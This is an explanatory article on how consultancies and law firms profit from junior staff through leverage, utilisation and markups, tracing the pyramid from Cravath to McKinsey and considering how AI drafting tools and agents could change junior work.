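# The consulting pyramid: how firms profit from junior staff, and what cheap AI drafting does to the model

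## What is the consulting pyramid?

The consulting pyramid is the usual staffing structure of firms that sell professional advice, with a few partners at the top, a larger group of managers below them, and a broad base of junior staff at the bottom. Management consultancies, law firms and accounting firms all have some version of it. Partners are senior professionals who own part of the firm and share in its profits. Juniors are salaried analysts, associates or trainees early in their careers. Firms charge clients a good deal more for a junior's time than the junior costs, and partners keep much of the difference. Partners also choose most of their successors from these juniors.

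### One project, three layers

Suppose a supermarket chain cannot decide whether to close one of its two warehouses. A partner at a consultancy has known the chain's finance director for years and hears about the problem early. She turns the problem into a question a team can answer in ten weeks, agrees a price and signs the client. After that, she may spend a day a week on the project, mostly talking to the client's executives and reading what the team plans to show them.

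A manager runs the work from day to day. He splits the question into parts (transport costs, leases, redundancy payments, the risk of empty shelves), hands them out, reads the drafts and sends most of them back. Three juniors get the delivery records out of the client's systems and clean them, interview the depot supervisors, look up what rival chains did, build a spreadsheet that costs each option, and write the eighty slides that the partner will present. Much of this is drafting, which means producing the first full version of a research note, model, slide deck, contract or memo.

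David Maister, a consultant who had taught at Harvard Business School, gives the traditional nicknames for the three layers in *The Anatomy of a Consulting Firm* (2004). Finders bring in the business and scope it, minders manage the project and its team, and grinders do the analysis. He calls this an idealised structure, since in many firms everybody does some analysis. He likens it to a medieval craftsman's shop, where apprentices worked hard for the master in return for being taught the craft. A law firm's associates, junior partners and senior partners correspond to a consultancy's junior consultants, managers and vice presidents, according to Commoncog's *The Consulting Business Model*, a summary of Maister's earlier book.

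### Five terms

Five terms come up often in discussions of these firms. The examples in the table use an invented firm with ten partners, sixty other fee-earning staff and $15 million in yearly profit.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | Fee-earning non-partners per partner | 60 ÷ 10 = 6 |
| Utilisation | Share of a person's available hours that the firm bills to clients | A junior has 2,000 hours available and bills 1,500: 75 percent |
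| Markup multiple | Hourly rate charged for a person, divided by what an hour of that person costs the firm | $300 ÷ $100 = 3 |
| Profit per partner | The firm's yearly profit divided by the number of partners who share it | $15 million ÷ 10 = $1.5 million |
| Up-or-out | Rule or custom that a junior who does not win promotion in time leaves | An associate still waiting after six years finds another job |

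Law firms use the word "partner" in two senses, which affects how their leverage is calculated. Equity partners own a share of the firm. Non-equity partners have the title but earn a salary, so the table counts them as staff. At Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm with the highest revenue in the world, ABA Journal's *Kirkland holds steady as world’s highest-grossing firm* (2026) counts 1,823 partners of both kinds, and Above the Law's *The 2026 Am Law 100 Is Out, And Surprise* (2026) gives a total of 4,145 lawyers. That makes about 1.3 other lawyers for each partner, too few to look like a pyramid. But Kirkland took in $10.556 billion in 2025 and reported a profit of $11.121 million per equity partner, so it cannot have had more than about 950 equity partners, even if all its revenue had been profit. Its leverage ratio was therefore at least 3.4, and must have been a good deal higher because the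 firm pays thousands of salaries out of that revenue.

Profit per equity partner averaged $3,588,162 in 2025 across the hundred top-grossing US law firms (the "Am Law 100"), according to Above the Law's *2025 Was Hella Profitable For Biglaw* (2026). Utilisation can also be very high. The busiest firm in *The 2025 Am Law 100* (2025) averaged 1,934 billable hours per lawyer, or 93 percent of the hours in a year of forty-hour weeks with no holidays.

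### From Cravath to McKinsey

The pyramid has a fairly clear origin in New York. When Paul Cravath joined a Wall Street law firm in 1899, its law students and several of its qualified associates were unpaid. They lived on whatever clients they could find for themselves and earned their desk space by helping with the office's business. *The Cravath Firm and Its Predecessors* (Swaine, 1946), a history by one of Cravath's partners, describes the system that replaced this. Cravath put every associate on salary and banned private business. He hired men with high grades straight from law school, so that they would bring no habits from other offices. A new man watched a senior lawyer break a large problem into parts, then took one small part and worked it out exhaustively. Cravath also used to say that nobody should stay more than six years unless the partners had decided to make him a partner,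 except for a few research scholars and specialists.

Swaine defends that last rule by arguing that a man who has stopped growing blocks the people below him and loses his own ambition. By 1948 the firm had 23 partners and more than a hundred lawyers, a leverage ratio of over three.

Other New York firms adopted many of the same principles, and by about 1910 they were bidding against one another for the best graduates. *How Green Was My Valley* (2003), a study of law firms in Silicon Valley, calls the Cravath system the primary model for prestigious law firms and says lawyers are promoted or leave after five to nine years. On its website, Cravath presents its founder's system as a new model for other professional services firms as well.

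McKinsey roughly followed the model of large law firms. Marvin Bower, who co-founded McKinsey & Co. in its present form in 1939 and led it from 1950 to 1967, began as a lawyer at Jones Day, then one of Cleveland's leading firms, and set out to learn why it did so well. A 1940 McKinsey brochure, quoted in McDonald's *The making of the firm*, compared the firm's service on management problems to that of the larger law firms on legal ones. The staffing model followed more slowly. *Building the Professional Firm* (Bhidé, 1995) traces its development using McKinsey's archives and interviews with partners. Large law firms already hired people straight from school, but consultancies did not. In 1953 Bower persuaded his partners to recruit directly from business schools, despite the worry that clients would not accept advice from someone who might never have worked in a business.

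The firm adopted up-or-out in 1954, after several years of argument. Some partners saw no reason to dismiss consultants who did good work under brighter colleagues. Bower replied that people kept on as "workhorses" would damage morale. Two years later the partners tried a compromise by creating a permanent grade of senior consultant for specialists who had missed promotion. Four people received the title, but their colleagues soon saw them as second-class citizens, and the firm eventually dropped the grade.

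The effect on the staff was quick. Between 1950 and 1959 the share of McKinsey consultants with an MBA rose from 20 percent to over 80 percent and the median age fell by almost ten years, according to Business Insider's *How McKinsey Turned The MBA Into An Elite Degree*. (That article has Bower as a sceptic about the first business-school hires. Bhidé, who had the archives, has him as their advocate, and is the better witness.)

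### Steepness and ownership

How many juniors a partner can use depends mostly on the work. Maister compares one kind of practice to a pharmacy: the client wants a familiar service done accurately and cheaply, and juniors can do most of it by following a set method. He compares another kind to brain surgery: the client has a problem that could ruin the company and pays for exceptional talent. Partners can delegate much less of this work, so the firm relies on high fees instead of having many juniors per partner. A single firm may do both kinds of work. A partner who advises on a novel tax question needs far fewer juniors than one whose team prepares routine returns.

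The spread is easiest to see in law firms, because the trade press publishes their finances. Wachtell, with 272 lawyers, had the highest profit per equity partner of any firm in the 2026 ranking, $12.152 million. If its profit margin stayed near the 78 percent of the previous year's ranking, it had about ninety equity partners and a leverage ratio of around two. Simpson Thacher's leverage rose from four in 2018 to nearly seven in 2025, after it created a non-equity tier. Bloomberg Government's *Simpson Thacher Bucks Industry as Equity Partner Ranks Swell* links this rise to a doubling of profit per equity partner. Some of that doubling surely came from a booming market, since nearly every large firm's profits were rising by then.

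American law firms are generally moving towards steeper pyramids. LawFuel (2026) reports that the number of non-equity partners in the Am Law 100 grew by nearly 7 percent in 2025, while the number of equity partners grew by 2 percent. At somewhat smaller firms, leverage rose by 4 to 5 percent in the year, according to a Citi survey cited by Mayer Brown (2025).

The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG) are much larger than McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG). StrategyU's *The strategy consulting industry in 2026* (2026), a survey by a former employee of both consultancies, lists nearly 500,000 people at Deloitte and 276,030 at KPMG, the smallest of the four, against about 40,000 at McKinsey and 33,500 at BCG. The Big Four sell a great deal of audit, routine tax work and systems installation, much of it close to Maister's pharmacy, so one would expect their pyramids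 to have a broad base. Headcounts alone cannot confirm this, because they mix fee-earners with support staff.

These firms differ less in ownership than in size. Equity partners own the law firms, and the Big Four are networks of national firms, each owned by its own partners. McKinsey became a corporation in 1956 but let only active members hold shares. Members bought and sold the shares at book value (the value in the accounts), which was well below what an outsider would have paid, so young partners could afford to buy in. BCG's *2025 Annual Sustainability Report* describes the firm as a "privately owned partnership", although it too is legally a corporation. Accenture, the large technology consultancy, is the main exception among these firms because its shares trade on the stock market. Maister thought that public ownership pushes a firm to put more of its value into systems and less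 into individuals. Private ownership makes firms harder to study because, as he noted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The One-Firm Firm*, partnerships have no duty to show their inner workings and little reason to do so.

### Drafting tools and agents

A generative drafting tool is software that runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce new text on request. Given instructions and source documents, it returns a memo, contract clause, summary or slide text. An agent is a language model that can use other software. It can search, open files, write and run calculations, check the results and continue through many steps before a person sees anything.

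On the warehouse project, a drafting tool could write the note on rival chains and the text of most slides. An agent could clean the delivery records, build the cost model and make the charts. In law, the equivalent work is drafting a contract or searching a thousand old ones; in audit, it is matching invoices to entries in the accounts. Neither tool would do much to get a depot supervisor to admit that the delivery records are wrong. Somebody also still has to find the errors in the draft before the client does, and the time and money this takes is called the checking cost.

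The firms have been fairly open about which work they have in mind. Kate Smaje, who leads technology and AI at McKinsey, said in June 2025 that the firm did not need armies of analysts making PowerPoints, though she added that it would not necessarily employ fewer of them. StrategyU (2026) reports her remark, along with a claim by McKinsey's head, Bob Sternfels, that AI had saved the firm 1.5 million hours of search and synthesis in a year. That is a little under one working week for each of its 40,000 people. Sternfels has also described McKinsey as 40,000 humans and 20,000 agents, but the number of agents doesn't show how much work each one does. City AM's *AI-focused services make up 40 per cent of BCG’s 2025 revenue* reports that BCG staff now use AI tools daily.

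Drafting costs the partners money, but it also trains juniors, so making it cheaper is not purely good news for the partners. BCG gave each client-facing employee an average of 46 hours of formal training in 2025, about one week of the year, and those employees learned the rest mostly on projects. McKinsey's consultants also learn by working alongside senior colleagues, in what Fortune (2025) calls an apprenticeship model. An afternoon that an analyst spends on the warehouse spreadsheet therefore earns the partners a margin, brings the client closer to an answer, and teaches the analyst something a future partner will need to know. If a machine does many of those hours of work, both the profits and the supply of partners could change.

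## How do partners profit from junior hours?

A partner with junior staff profits from their hours as well as her own. How much she makes in a year depends on four ratios, which anyone with access to the firm's accounts can calculate.

### Four ratios

Start with profit divided by the number of partners. Bring in three more quantities (the firm's billings, the hours it bills and the number of lawyers it has) and that fraction becomes a chain:

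profit ÷ partners = (billings ÷ hours) × (hours ÷ lawyers) × (lawyers ÷ partners) × (profit ÷ billings)

Everything on the right cancels except profit and partners, so the equation is true of any firm in any year. Each link has a name:

profit per partner = average realised rate × utilisation × lawyers per partner × margin

The average realised rate is what the firm actually receives per hour, on average. Utilisation here means billed hours per lawyer per year, though elsewhere it is a percentage.

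KM/JD Consulting's *Law Firm Profitability Cases* (2011) applies the formula to an invented firm that is simple enough to check by hand. Its 100 partners each bill 1,500 hours a year at $600, and its 250 associates each bill 2,000 hours at $300. That makes $240 million in billings. Expenses are $144 million, which leaves a profit of $96 million, or $960,000 per partner. The four ratios give the same answer: $369 an hour, 1,857 hours per lawyer, 3.5 lawyers per partner and a margin of 40 percent. (The 3.5 includes the partner. The leverage ratio, which leaves partners out, is 2.5.)

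The expenses do not include pay for the partners, so part of a 40 percent margin in a partnership is their wages. The same margin would be extraordinary in a company that paid its senior people salaries.

The firm's size does not appear in the formula. If the firm had twice as many partners, associates, clients and offices, each partner would still make $960,000. Growth raises profit per partner only if it changes one of the ratios.

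The formula is less useful for predicting the effect of a change at a firm, because the ratios rarely change one at a time. *The law firm economic model (hourly billing)* splits the realised rate into the firm's standard rate and the share of that rate it collects after discounts and write-offs (its "realisation"). If the firm raises its standard rate, some clients will bargain harder and realisation will fall. If it raises associates' billable-hour target, most will meet it, but tired lawyers work less efficiently, clients resist paying more for the same work, and some associates quit.

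KM/JD Consulting describes a law firm whose profit per partner rises even though its average rate and margin fall. Some partners give up an hour a week of billable time to train associates and write model forms, and associates can then do a tenth of those partners' work. The partners fill their free time with new business, and the firm hires 41 more associates. The average rate falls to $361 and the margin to 38 percent, which would look bad in a management report. But the firm now has 3.91 lawyers per partner, and profit per partner rises by 4.6 percent.

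### What the associates add

How much of the $960,000 comes from associates depends on what they cost, but the $144 million total doesn't separate their costs from the firm's other costs. Suppose each associate costs $300,000 a year in pay and avoidable overhead, meaning costs the firm would eventually stop paying if it no longer employed her. The 250 associates then account for $75 million. The other $69 million covers fixed costs such as the main offices, the library, the computer systems and the support staff.

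| | Whole firm | Per partner |
|---|---|---|
| Partners' own billings | $90 million | $900,000 |
| Associates' billings | $150 million | $1,500,000 |
| Associates' pay and avoidable overhead | −$75 million | −$750,000 |
| Fixed cost | −$69 million | −$690,000 |
| Profit | $96 million | $960,000 |

An associate who bills 2,000 hours costs the firm $150 per billed hour, and the client pays $300, so her markup multiple is 2. She covers her own cost once she has billed 1,000 hours, and the fees from her remaining hours go towards fixed costs and profit. The break-even point is the planned hours divided by the markup multiple, so an associate with a multiple of 3 would break even a third of the way through her planned hours.

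An associate brings in $600,000 a year and costs $300,000. With two and a half associates per partner, associates contribute $750,000 of each partner's $960,000 profit. If all the associates left and the fixed cost stayed the same, each partner's profit would fall to $210,000, even though she bills $900,000 for her own time.

Partners also gain more from extra associate hours than from extra hours of their own. If every partner billed one more hour a week (50 a year), profit per partner would rise by $30,000. If every associate did the same, it would rise by $37,500. An associate's hour sells for half as much, but there are more than twice as many associates as partners.

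The $300,000 is an assumption and may be low. When KM/JD's model firm adds 41 associates, its expenses rise by $403,200 for each. At that cost, the markup multiple would be about 1.5, an associate would need 1,344 hours to break even, and associates would contribute $492,000 per partner. That is still about half the profit, but it leaves much less room for a bad year.

### Why idle juniors are expensive

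Most of a junior's cost does not depend on how busy she is. The firm pays her salary every month, is committed to a lease on her office for years, spent the recruiting money before she arrived, and did much of her training before she was much use to a client. It could save her $300,000 over a year or two by shrinking, but very little of it by next month. In the short run, then, nearly all of the $144 million is fixed, and an hour she doesn't bill costs the partners the full $300 because they save nothing on her pay.

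Suppose work is slow and each associate bills 1,800 hours instead of 2,000. Billings fall by $15 million while expenses stay the same, so profit per partner drops from $960,000 to $810,000. A 10 percent fall in associates' hours therefore cuts partners' income by 16 percent. If the firm could have gone from 250 associates to 225 overnight and kept the rest fully busy, each partner would have lost $75,000 instead of $150,000. With all 250 still employed, partners make $210,000 each at 1,000 hours per associate and nothing at 720.

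Profit also falls when the firm cannot charge for hours an associate has worked. In another of KM/JD's cases, the firm writes off 10 percent of associates' hours and 5 percent of partners' hours, because the work took too long or the client objected to the bill. If it halves those write-offs and sells the recovered time to other clients, profit per partner rises by 11 percent without anyone working longer hours.

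This gives a firm with idle staff a strong reason to cut prices. If an associate would otherwise have no work this month, almost any fee is better than none. Over a year, however, her fees must average more than $150 an hour for the firm to gain from employing her. Clients who got a lower price in a quiet month may also expect it in a busy one.

OGC's *Guide to consultancy pricing* (2008), which the British government wrote for officials who hire consultants, explains that long assignments keep staff from sitting "on the bench" between projects. An official who can promise five days a week for several months should therefore ask for a lower rate. The guide also points out that when consultancies set their prices, they assume lower utilisation than they would expect in a good year. In a good year, they then earn more than planned, with hardly any extra cost.

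### Guru Associates

Maister uses his own invented consultancy, Guru Associates, and works out its staffing from its projects. A typical project needs half of a senior's time, all of a manager's, and three full-time juniors. Seniors and managers are expected to bill 75 percent of their time and juniors 90 percent. Guru's four seniors can together bill the equivalent of three full-time people, enough for six projects. Those projects need the equivalent of six full-time managers and eighteen full-time juniors, so at these targets the firm must employ eight managers and twenty juniors.

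Guru's leverage ratio is 7, and the kind of projects it sells determines that ratio. If Guru hired ten more juniors without changing its mix of projects, they would mostly sit idle. If it won a run of projects that needed more senior time, it would have too few seniors and too many juniors. Growth alone would not make the partners richer either. In Maister's example, the firm must expand to keep its promises of promotion, and profit per partner stays the same when it does.

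Each senior bills $300,000 a year, and overhead is $40,000 per professional. A senior without staff would make $260,000. With seven staff members, each senior makes $420,000.

Maister then writes that about 60 percent of each partner's profit comes from the staff, but his own figures give 38 percent ($160,000 of $420,000). The other 62 percent comes from the partner's own billing, so he may have swapped the two shares.

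Even the correct figure is well below the one for KM/JD's model firm, where associates supply $750,000 of the $960,000 profit per partner, or 78 percent. The main reason is that Maister charges $40,000 of overhead to every professional before he counts the profit from staff, whereas the 78 percent is calculated with the whole $69 million of fixed cost charged to the partners. Spreading that $69 million equally over all 350 lawyers, at about $197,000 each, reduces the associates' share of profit to 27 percent.

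Both methods are valid. The first suits a partner who wonders what would happen if half the associates had no work this year, because the firm would still have to pay for its offices and systems. Something closer to the second suits partners deciding whether to run a much smaller firm ten years from now. Anyone who quotes a single percentage for how much partners "make from juniors" has chosen how to treat overhead, usually without saying so.

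### Why a markup is not a profit margin

At KM/JD's model firm, partners keep about 17 percent of the price of an associate's hour, even though the markup multiple is 2. The client pays $300, of which $150 covers the associate. Her equal share of the fixed cost is another $99 per billed hour, which leaves about $51 for the partners.

The gap is even wider if one compares the fee with salary alone, as clients and juniors tend to do. According to OGC, a consultant's day rate also has to cover pension and social insurance contributions, holidays, selling and marketing, buildings, support staff, training, and the risk that a project goes wrong. The terms can also be confusing, because OGC uses "margin" for indirect overhead and profit together and "mark-up" for profit alone, while many other people use "markup" for everything above cost.

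The guide includes an illustrative rate card, with round numbers that do not describe any real firm. A junior consultant on £30,000 is billed at up to £700 a day for 202 days a year. A managing consultant on £150,000 is billed at £1,750 a day for 146 days, since much of the remaining time goes on finding new business. The junior covers her salary in 43 billed days and the managing consultant in 86. After salary, the junior, the cheapest person on the card, leaves the firm about £111,000 a year, slightly more than the roughly £106,000 from the managing consultant, the most expensive. OGC advises buyers to look at the juniors' rates as well as haggling over the partner's, because it thinks most of the profit lies in the juniors' rates.

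### Real rate cards and real pay

Consultancies seldom publish their prices, but those that want government work often have to. In the United States, firms agree hourly rates with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, and the lists are public. The table below uses rates from McKinsey's *Authorized Federal Supply Schedule FSS Price List* (2024), BCG's *Authorized Federal Supply Schedule (FSS) Price List* (2024) and IBM's *Professional Services SIN's Labor Rates*. Job titles differ between firms, so they are matched roughly by experience.

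| Level | McKinsey, from September 2024 | BCG, year to September 2026 | IBM, from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two years' experience | $339 | $461 | $106 |
| Three or four years | $498 | $547 | $160 |
| Project manager | $834 | $811 | $238 |
| Most senior grade | $1,194 | $1,273 | $310 |

According to Management Consulted, a company that coaches job applicants, McKinsey, BCG and Bain paid new US hires with only an undergraduate degree $135,000 to $140,000 in their first year, including bonus. New hires with an MBA got $270,000 to $285,000. The Irish Times, which published the figures, reports that the firms' offers for 2026 were no higher.

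A McKinsey business analyst billed at $339.45 an hour for 1,500 hours brings in about $509,000, which is 3.6 times a new hire's $140,000 package. The comparison is approximate because the grade requires a year's experience. Adding a quarter to her pay for benefits and payroll taxes lowers the multiple to 2.9. The firm recovers that fuller cost after she bills 516 hours, or about thirteen weeks of full-time work.

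The more experienced associate, billed at $498 an hour, brings in about $747,000 for the same hours. That is between 2.6 and 2.8 times an MBA's pay package, a lower multiple than the less experienced consultant's, but it leaves the firm more dollars after her pay.

At IBM's entry rate, the same 1,500 hours would bring in $159,000. A firm charging that rate could not pay strategy-firm salaries and cover its overhead, so it has to hire people at lower salaries, bill more hours per person, or both.

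At these rates, the ten-week warehouse project costs the client about $827,000. That includes $86,000 for a partner working one day a week at $1,072 an hour, $334,000 for a full-time manager and $407,000 for three full-time analysts. Nearly half of the total is for the analysts and about a tenth is for the partner, even though the supermarket's finance director thinks he is hiring the partner. While the analysts are on the project, the client pays five times their pay packages. Over the year, the multiple falls to 3.6 because the firm also pays them for weeks when they aren't billed to a client.

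Published British prices are less complete. KPMG's *SFIA Rate Card* (2024), for public bodies buying through a framework called G-Cloud, lists seven levels, from £400 a day for someone who follows instructions to £2,855 for someone who sets strategy. The second-lowest level costs £995. PwC quotes a range of £100 to £2,750 on the same framework, which is too wide to be much use to a buyer. Officials blacked out the day rate for every grade in *Call-Off Schedule 5 (Pricing Details)* of a Deloitte contract, under a separate framework for management consultancy, as commercially sensitive.

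Published rates also differ from what firms actually collect. OGC compares a rate card to a hotel's walk-in price and says that consultancies often settle for less. BCG's list includes discounts of up to 1.5 percent for large orders, and agencies can negotiate more. So the multiples above are probably near the top of what the firms earn on this work. Private clients may pay more or less, and many agree a price for the whole project without ever seeing an hourly rate.

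On these lists, a McKinsey senior partner costs the government only three and a half times as much per hour as a business analyst. OGC estimates that the most senior people may bill as little as 30 to 40 percent of their time. At McKinsey's top rate, that would bring in $716,000 to $955,000 over a 2,000-hour year, before overhead. Anything senior partners make beyond that has to come from other people's hours.

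It also explains why partners will accept steep discounts on work that uses many juniors. Simons, in *The profit motive*, an article for Irish solicitors, compares three imaginary partners by what they bring in after associates' pay but before overhead. One bills 1,600 hours, uses one associate hour for each of her own, and collects 95 percent of her standard rates. Another bills only 1,200 hours and collects only 75 percent, but uses 4.2 associate hours for each of her own. They come out almost level, at €979,000 and €976,000. (Simons says he sets associates' pay at a third of their billing rate, but his tables use 30 percent. At a full third, the second partner would fall about €30,000 behind.)

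Simons does the same for single pieces of work, dividing what each earns by the partner hours spent on it, because partner time is the resource a law firm most needs to use well. He compares two matters. The first takes equal hours from partners and associates, and the client pays the full rate. The second takes three associate hours per partner hour, and the client gets 20 percent off. Despite the discount, the second earns €744 per partner hour, against €648 for the first.

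## How can one partner's judgement cover many juniors?

A firm profits from using several associate hours for each partner hour only if the client gets work nearly as good as the partner's own. Yet the people who do most of that work may be a year or two out of university. Firms bring juniors' work closer to the partner's standard by giving them a method to follow, checking their drafts in stages, and having them refer hard questions to senior colleagues.

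On the warehouse project, a junior costing a closure starts from a spreadsheet the firm built for an earlier client, so she doesn't have to invent a method. The spreadsheet already has a row for the lease penalty, which she would have forgotten. According to Maister, even expensive strategy firms have turned the analysis of costs and market shares into set procedures that junior staff can carry out accurately.

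Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, points out that people usually need tacit knowledge, skill that nobody can fully write down, to interpret written instructions and adapt them to a real case. A junior can fill in every row correctly and still not notice that the depot counts returned pallets twice. So the manager compares the junior's totals with the chain's accounts and questions her assumptions. The partner reads something much shorter and mostly checks whether the conclusion makes sense. She will catch few arithmetic errors that way, so she relies on the manager to have caught them.

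### Garicano's knowledge hierarchy

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, models mathematically how workers pass questions up a hierarchy. In his model, ordinary workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems, and specialists deal with the exceptional ones. This arrangement makes sense when it is hard to match a problem with someone who can solve it. A finance director often can't tell whether his question needs a partner, and letting a junior try first is a fairly cheap way to find out.

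Suppose juniors refer a share *u* of their problems to a senior, and each referral takes her a fraction *h* of the time a junior spends on a problem. Each junior then uses up *h* × *u* of a senior's working time. A senior who does nothing but answer referrals can support this many juniors:

span = 1 ÷ (*h* × *u*)

If juniors refer 20 percent of their problems to a senior (*u*), and each referral takes the senior half as long as a junior spends on a problem (*h*), each junior takes up a tenth of the senior's time, so one senior can cover ten juniors. If they refer 40 percent, one senior can cover five. Better training or templates, or an AI tool that answered some of the juniors' questions, would lower *u*. Firms can also lower *h* by teaching juniors to write down their question and gather the documents before they ask.

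The span also depends on what the senior does with a referral. In Garicano's model, she explains the answer and the junior carries on. Garicano and Hubbard (2005) adapt the model to law firms in *Managerial Leverage Is Limited By the Extent of the Market*. In their version, the partner solves the hard problems herself and also starts with a client of her own. If a fifth of all problems are too hard for associates, she can have only four associates, because the five lawyers take on five clients' worth of problems and the hard fifth fills her time.

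Adding a layer of managers lets one partner support many more juniors. In the earlier case with a span of ten, if managers can answer three quarters of the questions juniors refer, a partner who spends half a problem's time on each remaining question can support four managers and forty juniors. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005), in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, note that consulting and referral markets can do the same job as layers within a firm. For example, the supermarket's managers solve what they can, and the chain takes the rest to a consultancy.

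Real firms have far fewer than forty juniors per partner. Even Simpson Thacher's leverage ratio is only about seven. One reason is that partners spend much of their time selling and looking after clients. Another is that the formula leaves out checking. It counts only the problems that juniors know they can't solve, but a junior who is confidently wrong won't refer the problem to a partner.

Suppose the senior also spends a tenth of a problem's time checking each piece of work, whether or not the junior asked for help. The span becomes 1 ÷ (*h* × *u* + 0.1), which is five instead of ten. Checking also reduces the gain from having better juniors. Cutting referrals from 20 to 10 percent would double the span from ten to twenty without checking, but only raises it from five to about seven with checking.

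A firm could avoid referrals by training everyone to the partner's standard, but much of that training would go unused. Suppose a point of pensions law takes 200 hours to master and comes up in one matter out of fifty. A lawyer who handles ten matters a year on her own would use it once in five years. A partner whose associates bring her the hard parts of a hundred matters a year would use it twice a year. Both would spend the same 200 hours learning it, so the knowledge is worth much more to the partner with associates.

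### Evidence from American law offices

If this is right, law firms in bigger markets should have more associates per partner. In a small town, a lawyer who handled only tax might run out of work, so most lawyers do a bit of everything. In a big city she can specialise, which makes it worth learning her field in depth and using that knowledge to guide more associates.

Garicano and Hubbard tested this with confidential records on 11,633 law offices from the 1992 US Census of Services. They measured market size by county employment and adjusted for differences in local industries and population. The table gives their estimates, in percentage points, of the changes when the market doubles.

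| Share of all lawyers who are | All offices | Mainly business clients | Mainly individual clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an office with at least one associate | +4.3 | +5.6 | No clear change |
| Associates | +3.5 | +4.9 | No clear change |
| Partners in an office with associates | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

In larger markets, about the same share of lawyers are partners with associates, but those partners have more associates on average. The pattern does not appear in offices that mainly serve individuals. Garicano and Hubbard suggest that most individuals' legal problems are routine for a lawyer, so even a small-town generalist knows the answers and has little need to divide the work by difficulty.

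The results for paralegals and other support staff also fit the theory. State laws bar non-lawyers from giving clients legal advice, so a partner cannot hand the moderately hard questions to these staff. Among offices with business clients, non-lawyers make up 58 percent of staff in very small markets and 62 percent in very large ones. Across all offices, the associates' share of lawyers is about 25 percentage points higher in very large markets than in very small ones.

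Other explanations are possible. Big-city lawyers may get harder cases, but the results for business clients were similar in small, isolated counties, where Garicano and Hubbard found no sign that the mix of cases varied with market size. Or large offices may need more juniors for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Among offices with two to seven lawyers, adjusting for the exact number of lawyers reduced the effect on having an associate by about a third but did not remove it.

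In offices with 68 or more lawyers, however, the associates' share did not rise with market size. These offices are the most like those of the Am Law 100, so the study is least informative about the firms with the most famous pyramids. County employment may be a poor measure of their market, since top business lawyers have clients all over the country. Most offices in the data were hardly pyramids, as 73 percent had no associates. Among the offices that did have associates, most partners worked in ones with no more associates than partners.

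Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimate that this delegation raises lawyers' output by at least 30 percent, compared with lawyers in the same office who did not divide their work by difficulty. They reason that a partner will keep adding associates until the next one would cost as much as she brings in. If partners will pay a lot for one more associate, relative to the office's average revenue per lawyer, the team can't be losing much time to explaining and coordinating.

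They assume that a team's work is as good as its most skilled member's. The 30 percent is therefore an estimate of what delegation is worth if review and referral succeed, and is not evidence that they do.

### Maister's four kinds of practice

The share of questions that juniors must refer to a partner depends mostly on what the client is buying. Maister sorts professional work by how much the firm must tailor it and how much contact the client wants, which gives him two types besides the pharmacy and brain surgery.

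| Practice | What the client wants | How the firm makes money | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | A familiar service, accurate and cheap | Low fees, low costs | High |
| Nurse | A familiar service, with guidance throughout | Higher fees for good counselling | Lower than the pharmacist's |
| Brain surgeon | An original answer to a unique problem | High fees for rare expertise | Low to modest |
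| Psychotherapist | Help in working out what is wrong | High fees, or work for the rest of the firm | Lowest |

In a pharmacy, earlier jobs have settled most of the questions, so *u* is small. When nobody has seen the problem before, juniors must refer nearly everything. If they referred 80 percent of problems, and each referral took half the time a junior spends on a problem, a brain surgeon could support only two and a half juniors, even without checking their work.

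The span formula hardly applies to the psychotherapist. A chief executive who wants to talk through why her company is failing wants the partner there, and good preparation by juniors won't shorten the conversation much. The conversation may not earn much itself, but it can lead to work for other people in the firm. The partner on the warehouse project does something similar when her conversation with the finance director brings in ten weeks of work for three analysts.

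Garicano and Hubbard's findings are compatible with Maister's, although they associate deep expertise with more associates and he associates it with fewer. In Garicano and Hubbard's data, 45 percent of lawyers were specialists in offices without associates, compared with roughly 80 percent or more in offices with more associates than partners. A specialist's work can be familiar enough to delegate. A partner who handles only commercial leases sees similar problems every week, and so do her associates, who soon learn to solve most of them. Leverage stays low when the work is new even to the specialist, as it seems to be at Wachtell, which has high profits and low leverage.

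### Why clients accept work by juniors

Clients often can't judge professional work even after they have paid for it. If the supermarket closes a warehouse on a firm's advice and its profits then fall, the cause may be bad advice or higher fuel prices. The finance director is even less able to judge the analysts in advance, so he relies on the firm's reputation.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) gives a simple model of what a better firm is worth. If hiring the better law firm for a $100 million deal raises the chance of a satisfactory result from 95 to 97 percent, the client should be willing to pay up to $2 million more for that firm. For a $1 million dispute, the same improvement is worth only $20,000. A client with a lot at stake has little reason to argue about an associate's hourly rate if he trusts the firm to catch her mistakes.

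That trust might come from the way partners share profits and liability. In *A Theory of Partnerships*, Levin and Tadelis (2002) argue that sharing profits does more to protect quality, because it makes partners choosy about whom they let in. Partners in a traditional partnership were also personally liable for one another's mistakes, which gave them a strong reason to watch the quality of the work. Levin and Tadelis consider the importance of this liability unclear, because the vast majority of partnerships already had limited liability when they were writing.

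Suppose ten partners share a profit of $10 million equally. A candidate would bring in another $700,000 a year and accept a salary of $300,000. A company owned by outside shareholders would hire her and make $400,000. But if the partners admit her, eleven people share $10.7 million and each existing partner loses about $27,000, so they will turn down anyone who would bring in less than $1 million. The partnership therefore ends up with better people on average than the company, and a client who can't assess the people can at least see that the firm is a partnership.

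The partners give up some profitable hires this way. Levin and Tadelis show that an ordinary company makes more money where clients can judge quality easily, and they suggest that this may be why software firms are seldom partnerships. Where clients judge quality badly, a company can hire weaker people without its price falling much. Clients expect this and pay the company less from the start, so a partnership can earn more by being selective than it loses by passing up those hires.

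The theory fits the pyramid only partly. It assumes that partners do all the work themselves, so it mainly explains the quality of the person who reviews the draft, not of the junior who wrote it. It also depends on partners sharing profits fairly equally, and many law firms now pay partners according to the business they bring in. Levin and Tadelis add that a firm weakens its guarantee if it keeps senior lawyers without making them full partners. Simpson Thacher's clients do not seem to have minded its non-equity tier much, though a booming market could have hidden some loss of trust.

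### Do clients pay for judgement?

Sceptics doubt that clients are buying judgement. The supermarket may have able analysts of its own but nobody free for ten weeks, in which case it is paying for extra staff. Or its directors may already have decided to close the warehouse and want a well-known firm's name on the recommendation when the unions object.

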